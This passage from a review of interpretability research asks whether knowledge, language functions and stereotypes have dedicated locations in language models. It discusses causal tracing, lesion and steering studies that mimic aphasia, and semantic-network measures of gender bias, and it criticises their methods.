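Transformers also apply the same weights to many tokens, whereas the small networks represent one item at a time. Causal tracing could therefore find a sharply defined location at the token "Needle" even if the weights that produced it were completely distributed. Setting a weight to zero affects every token, while disabling a module at one token leaves it working at the others.

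Distributed storage is compatible with some claims about layers. In Rumelhart's network, every fact passes through the same hidden units on the way to the output. An experimenter could correctly conclude that those units matter for all the facts without finding a separate place for any one of them. Similarly, middle MLP modules could be important for recalling facts in general, while each fact is spread over many neurons that also serve other facts. The small networks mainly cast doubt on claims that a *particular* fact or stereotype has its own place.

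### Neurons that seem to stand for one thing

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that researchers had been too quick to reject localist coding, in which a unit stands for a single thing, such as one word or one face, even if other units respond to it more weakly. He pointed to neurons that respond to very few of the stimuli in experiments, which he considered at least as consistent with localist coding as with distributed coding.

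Plaut and McClelland replied that a highly selective response doesn't show that the cell alone represents the thing, since many other cells may contribute. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman objected that experimenters can test only a small sample of what a person knows. As a made-up example, suppose that a neuron responds to 50 of the 10,000 things a person can recognise, and that an experimenter shows pictures of 100 of them, chosen at random. If the neuron responds at all, there is a 77% chance that it will respond to exactly one picture. It will then look like a dedicated detector even though it responds to 49 other things.

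Experimenters can switch artificial neurons off and test them on far more inputs than they can biological neurons. The results so far fit the views of Bowers's critics better than a strict localist code. The Google DeepMind team's work on athletes found no sign of a neuron for Michael Jordan, and the baseball neuron it identified also responded to unrelated text. These experiments don't rule out dedicated neurons elsewhere, but anyone who claims to have found one needs to test unrelated inputs as well as the expected ones.

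### Looking for categories in GPT-2

Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, tested whether whole subjects have their own places in a model even if single facts don't. They used 34 concepts and about 122,000 statements, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two sets of concepts followed biological classification from the American crow or the domestic dog to all organisms with complex cells. The others covered 11 organ systems of the human body and nine systems of a car, to represent relations between parts and wholes.

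They applied causal tracing to the statements that three GPT-2 models completed correctly. GPT-2 XL completed 20–23% of the statements correctly. For each concept, they ranked the layers by the average effect of MLP modules at the last subject token. They then calculated rank correlations between concepts, where 1 means that the layers have the same order of importance for both concepts. The table includes a comparison with the mixed facts that Meng and colleagues had traced.

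| Comparison | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird concepts with one another | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Dog concepts with one another | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Bird with dog concepts | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Organ systems with one another | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Organ systems with car systems | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Bird concepts with mixed facts | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

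Burger and colleagues conclude that related categories use similar areas, especially in biological classification, but that individual concepts don't have distinct layers. The second conclusion has better support. In GPT-2 XL, the most important layers for the American crow and each successively broader group were 5, 4, 16, 5, 15, 15, 5 and 11, which doesn't match the order of the hierarchy.

The evidence for related areas is less consistent. In GPT-2 Large, bird concepts resembled dog concepts more than they resembled one another. In GPT-2 XL, organ systems had more in common with car systems than with other organ systems. Comparing category averages would remove some noise and might explain part of this, but the organ-system result still would not be evidence for a region devoted to anatomy.

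The low correlations with the mixed facts may reflect the type of sentence more than its subject. The generated statements often end in a general word, as in "Breathing efficiency varies with physical fitness", and the answer is sometimes only the last word. The answer to one sample prompt, which begins "The first bronchi to branch from the trachea", is "bronchi", so the model could copy the word from earlier in the sentence. Since Saynova and others found that recall and generic text completion produce different traces, Burger and colleagues would need to separate these cases before attributing the difference to categories of knowledge.

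### Damaging attention and MLP weights

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied lesions directly to transformers. Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. They worked with five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and damaged one of seven weight matrices in one layer at a time. Four of the matrices belong to the attention module and three to the MLP module. The damaged matrix is

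W′ = W × M (multiplied entry by entry)

where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise. A severity s of 0.25 removes about a quarter of the weights, and a severity of 1 removes all of them. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the damaged models' answers to 20 prompts for symptoms such as unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition.

The overall rates were similar. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The kinds of symptom differed somewhat more. MLP damage led to more unclear meaning, stock phrases and departures from the topic, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and the form of words. To measure the contrast, Roll and colleagues treated the symptom rates as a vector and calculated the distance between the two types of damage:

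distance = √(sum of squared differences in symptom rates)

The difference averaged 3.7 percentage points and was 8.1 when they removed an entire matrix. It remained after they matched responses for length or total number of symptoms, and it had the same direction in all three model families.

This is evidence of different roles, but the roles overlap heavily. No type of damage produced only semantic symptoms, although we might expect one to if the model had a dedicated store of meaning. Lesions of equal severity can also do different amounts of damage. In Llama-3.2-1B, each MLP matrix has about 16.8 million weights, compared with 4.2 million in the attention query matrix and 1 million in the key matrix. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't perfectly match the lesions by their effect on the model.

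Semantic symptoms were most common after damage in the first half of the network, and several grammatical symptoms peaked in the very first layers. Problems with fluency and word form peaked about 60% of the way through, and lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. The map shows each symptom relative to its own highest and lowest rates, so a rare symptom can seem as strongly localised as a common one. Early damage also changes the input to every later layer, so it may disrupt meaning without removing any stored semantic knowledge.

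At 7 billion parameters, removing a matrix from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once brought the symptoms back. Other layers may have compensated for the missing matrix, an effect called self-repair, so some of the layers that showed no symptoms when damaged alone may still matter.

The damaged models' outputs didn't closely resemble the language of people with aphasia. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human texts (which included some from people without aphasia) and 14.4% of the model outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the model outputs. Plaut's argument would apply even if the symptoms had matched, because differently organised systems can produce similar symptoms.

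### Lesions chosen to imitate a type of aphasia

In October 2026, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reported a search for attention heads whose removal produces a chosen type of aphasia. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and fragmentary, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The team trained a classifier to recognise types of aphasia in transcripts and distinguish them from "model scrambles", such as endless repetition or stray brackets. The classifier was 83.3% accurate on new transcripts.

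The search first removes each head separately and ranks the heads by how aphasic the resulting text looks. It then removes more and more heads in that order until the classifier gives the target type a probability above 50%. Finally, it restores any heads it can without losing the effect. The search worked in 54 of 66 settings, which combined 11 models, two tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich) and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia).

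*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* concludes that the search can isolate discrete circuits for different language functions, although these are densely entangled. Its other results fit the second part of that conclusion better than the first:

- The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and three times as many heads as chance would produce.
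- Heads whose removal made an answer look more like Broca's aphasia usually made it look more like Wernicke's too (a median rank correlation of 0.93).
- On new prompts, the lesions generally damaged language, but the targeted type appeared in only 1 of 184 answers.

Damaging a real circuit for grammar should affect grammar in more than one story. The search chose each lesion because it produced the right label for one answer, so the label may reflect a lucky combination of damaged heads. Plaut raised a similar concern about single cases, but here the experimenters deliberately selected the cases.

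Steering transferred to new prompts better than lesions did. The team averaged the residual stream over patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for people without aphasia, and added the difference to an intact model at one layer. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The Broca and Wernicke directions were still similar, with median cosines of 0.79–0.90. The team chose the layer and strength by searching for settings that worked, so the results show where an intervention can produce the behaviour, not which layer normally controls grammar or meaning.

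Reversing a lesion also did not help locate it. Removing the aphasia direction from the damaged model eliminated the target symptoms in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction did so in 50 or 51. Most of the resulting text was scrambled rather than healthy.

Studies don't yet agree on which layers produce a given symptom when damaged. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes work by Yang and others in which damaging late layers of picture-naming models produced invented words. Roll and colleagues found that invented words occurred mostly after damage to the first half of the network. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the same symptom may come from different layers in each.

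### Networks of words and gender stereotypes

Psychologists also use "semantic network" to mean a map of words, with links between those that people associate. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) compared such maps for people and for two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each map had three layers, which are unrelated to transformer layers. One linked words to free associations ("doctor" to "hospital"), one to the words in their definitions, and one to related categories ("doctor" to "physician").

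To measure gender bias, Abramski and colleagues activated a word such as "man" or "woman" and let the activation spread along the links for a fixed number of steps. In their simplified example, "doctor" ends with an activation of 0.3 when they start from "man" and 0.2 when they start from "woman", which indicates a male stereotype. They used five pairs of starting words and 172 target words about traits, professions, home and career, and art and science.

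In the human map, bias was strongest among free associations and weaker among definitions and categories. The models showed no consistent pattern. Their associations and categories also overlapped so much that the team could merge them with little loss of information, which was not true of the human map. Abramski and colleagues suggest that people have separate kinds of conceptual knowledge that help regulate bias, and that the models lack this separation.

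Some of the difference between people and models may, however, come from how the data were collected. Thousands of volunteers supplied the human associations, but the definitions and categories came from WordNet, an edited reference database. The models had to produce all three from prompts, and when asked for the opposite of "chair", they tended to answer "table" instead of leaving a blank.

The study also measures only behaviour, so it cannot link a stereotype to any part of the models that produced it. Two models could give the same associations for "nurse" and "doctor" while relying on different layers.
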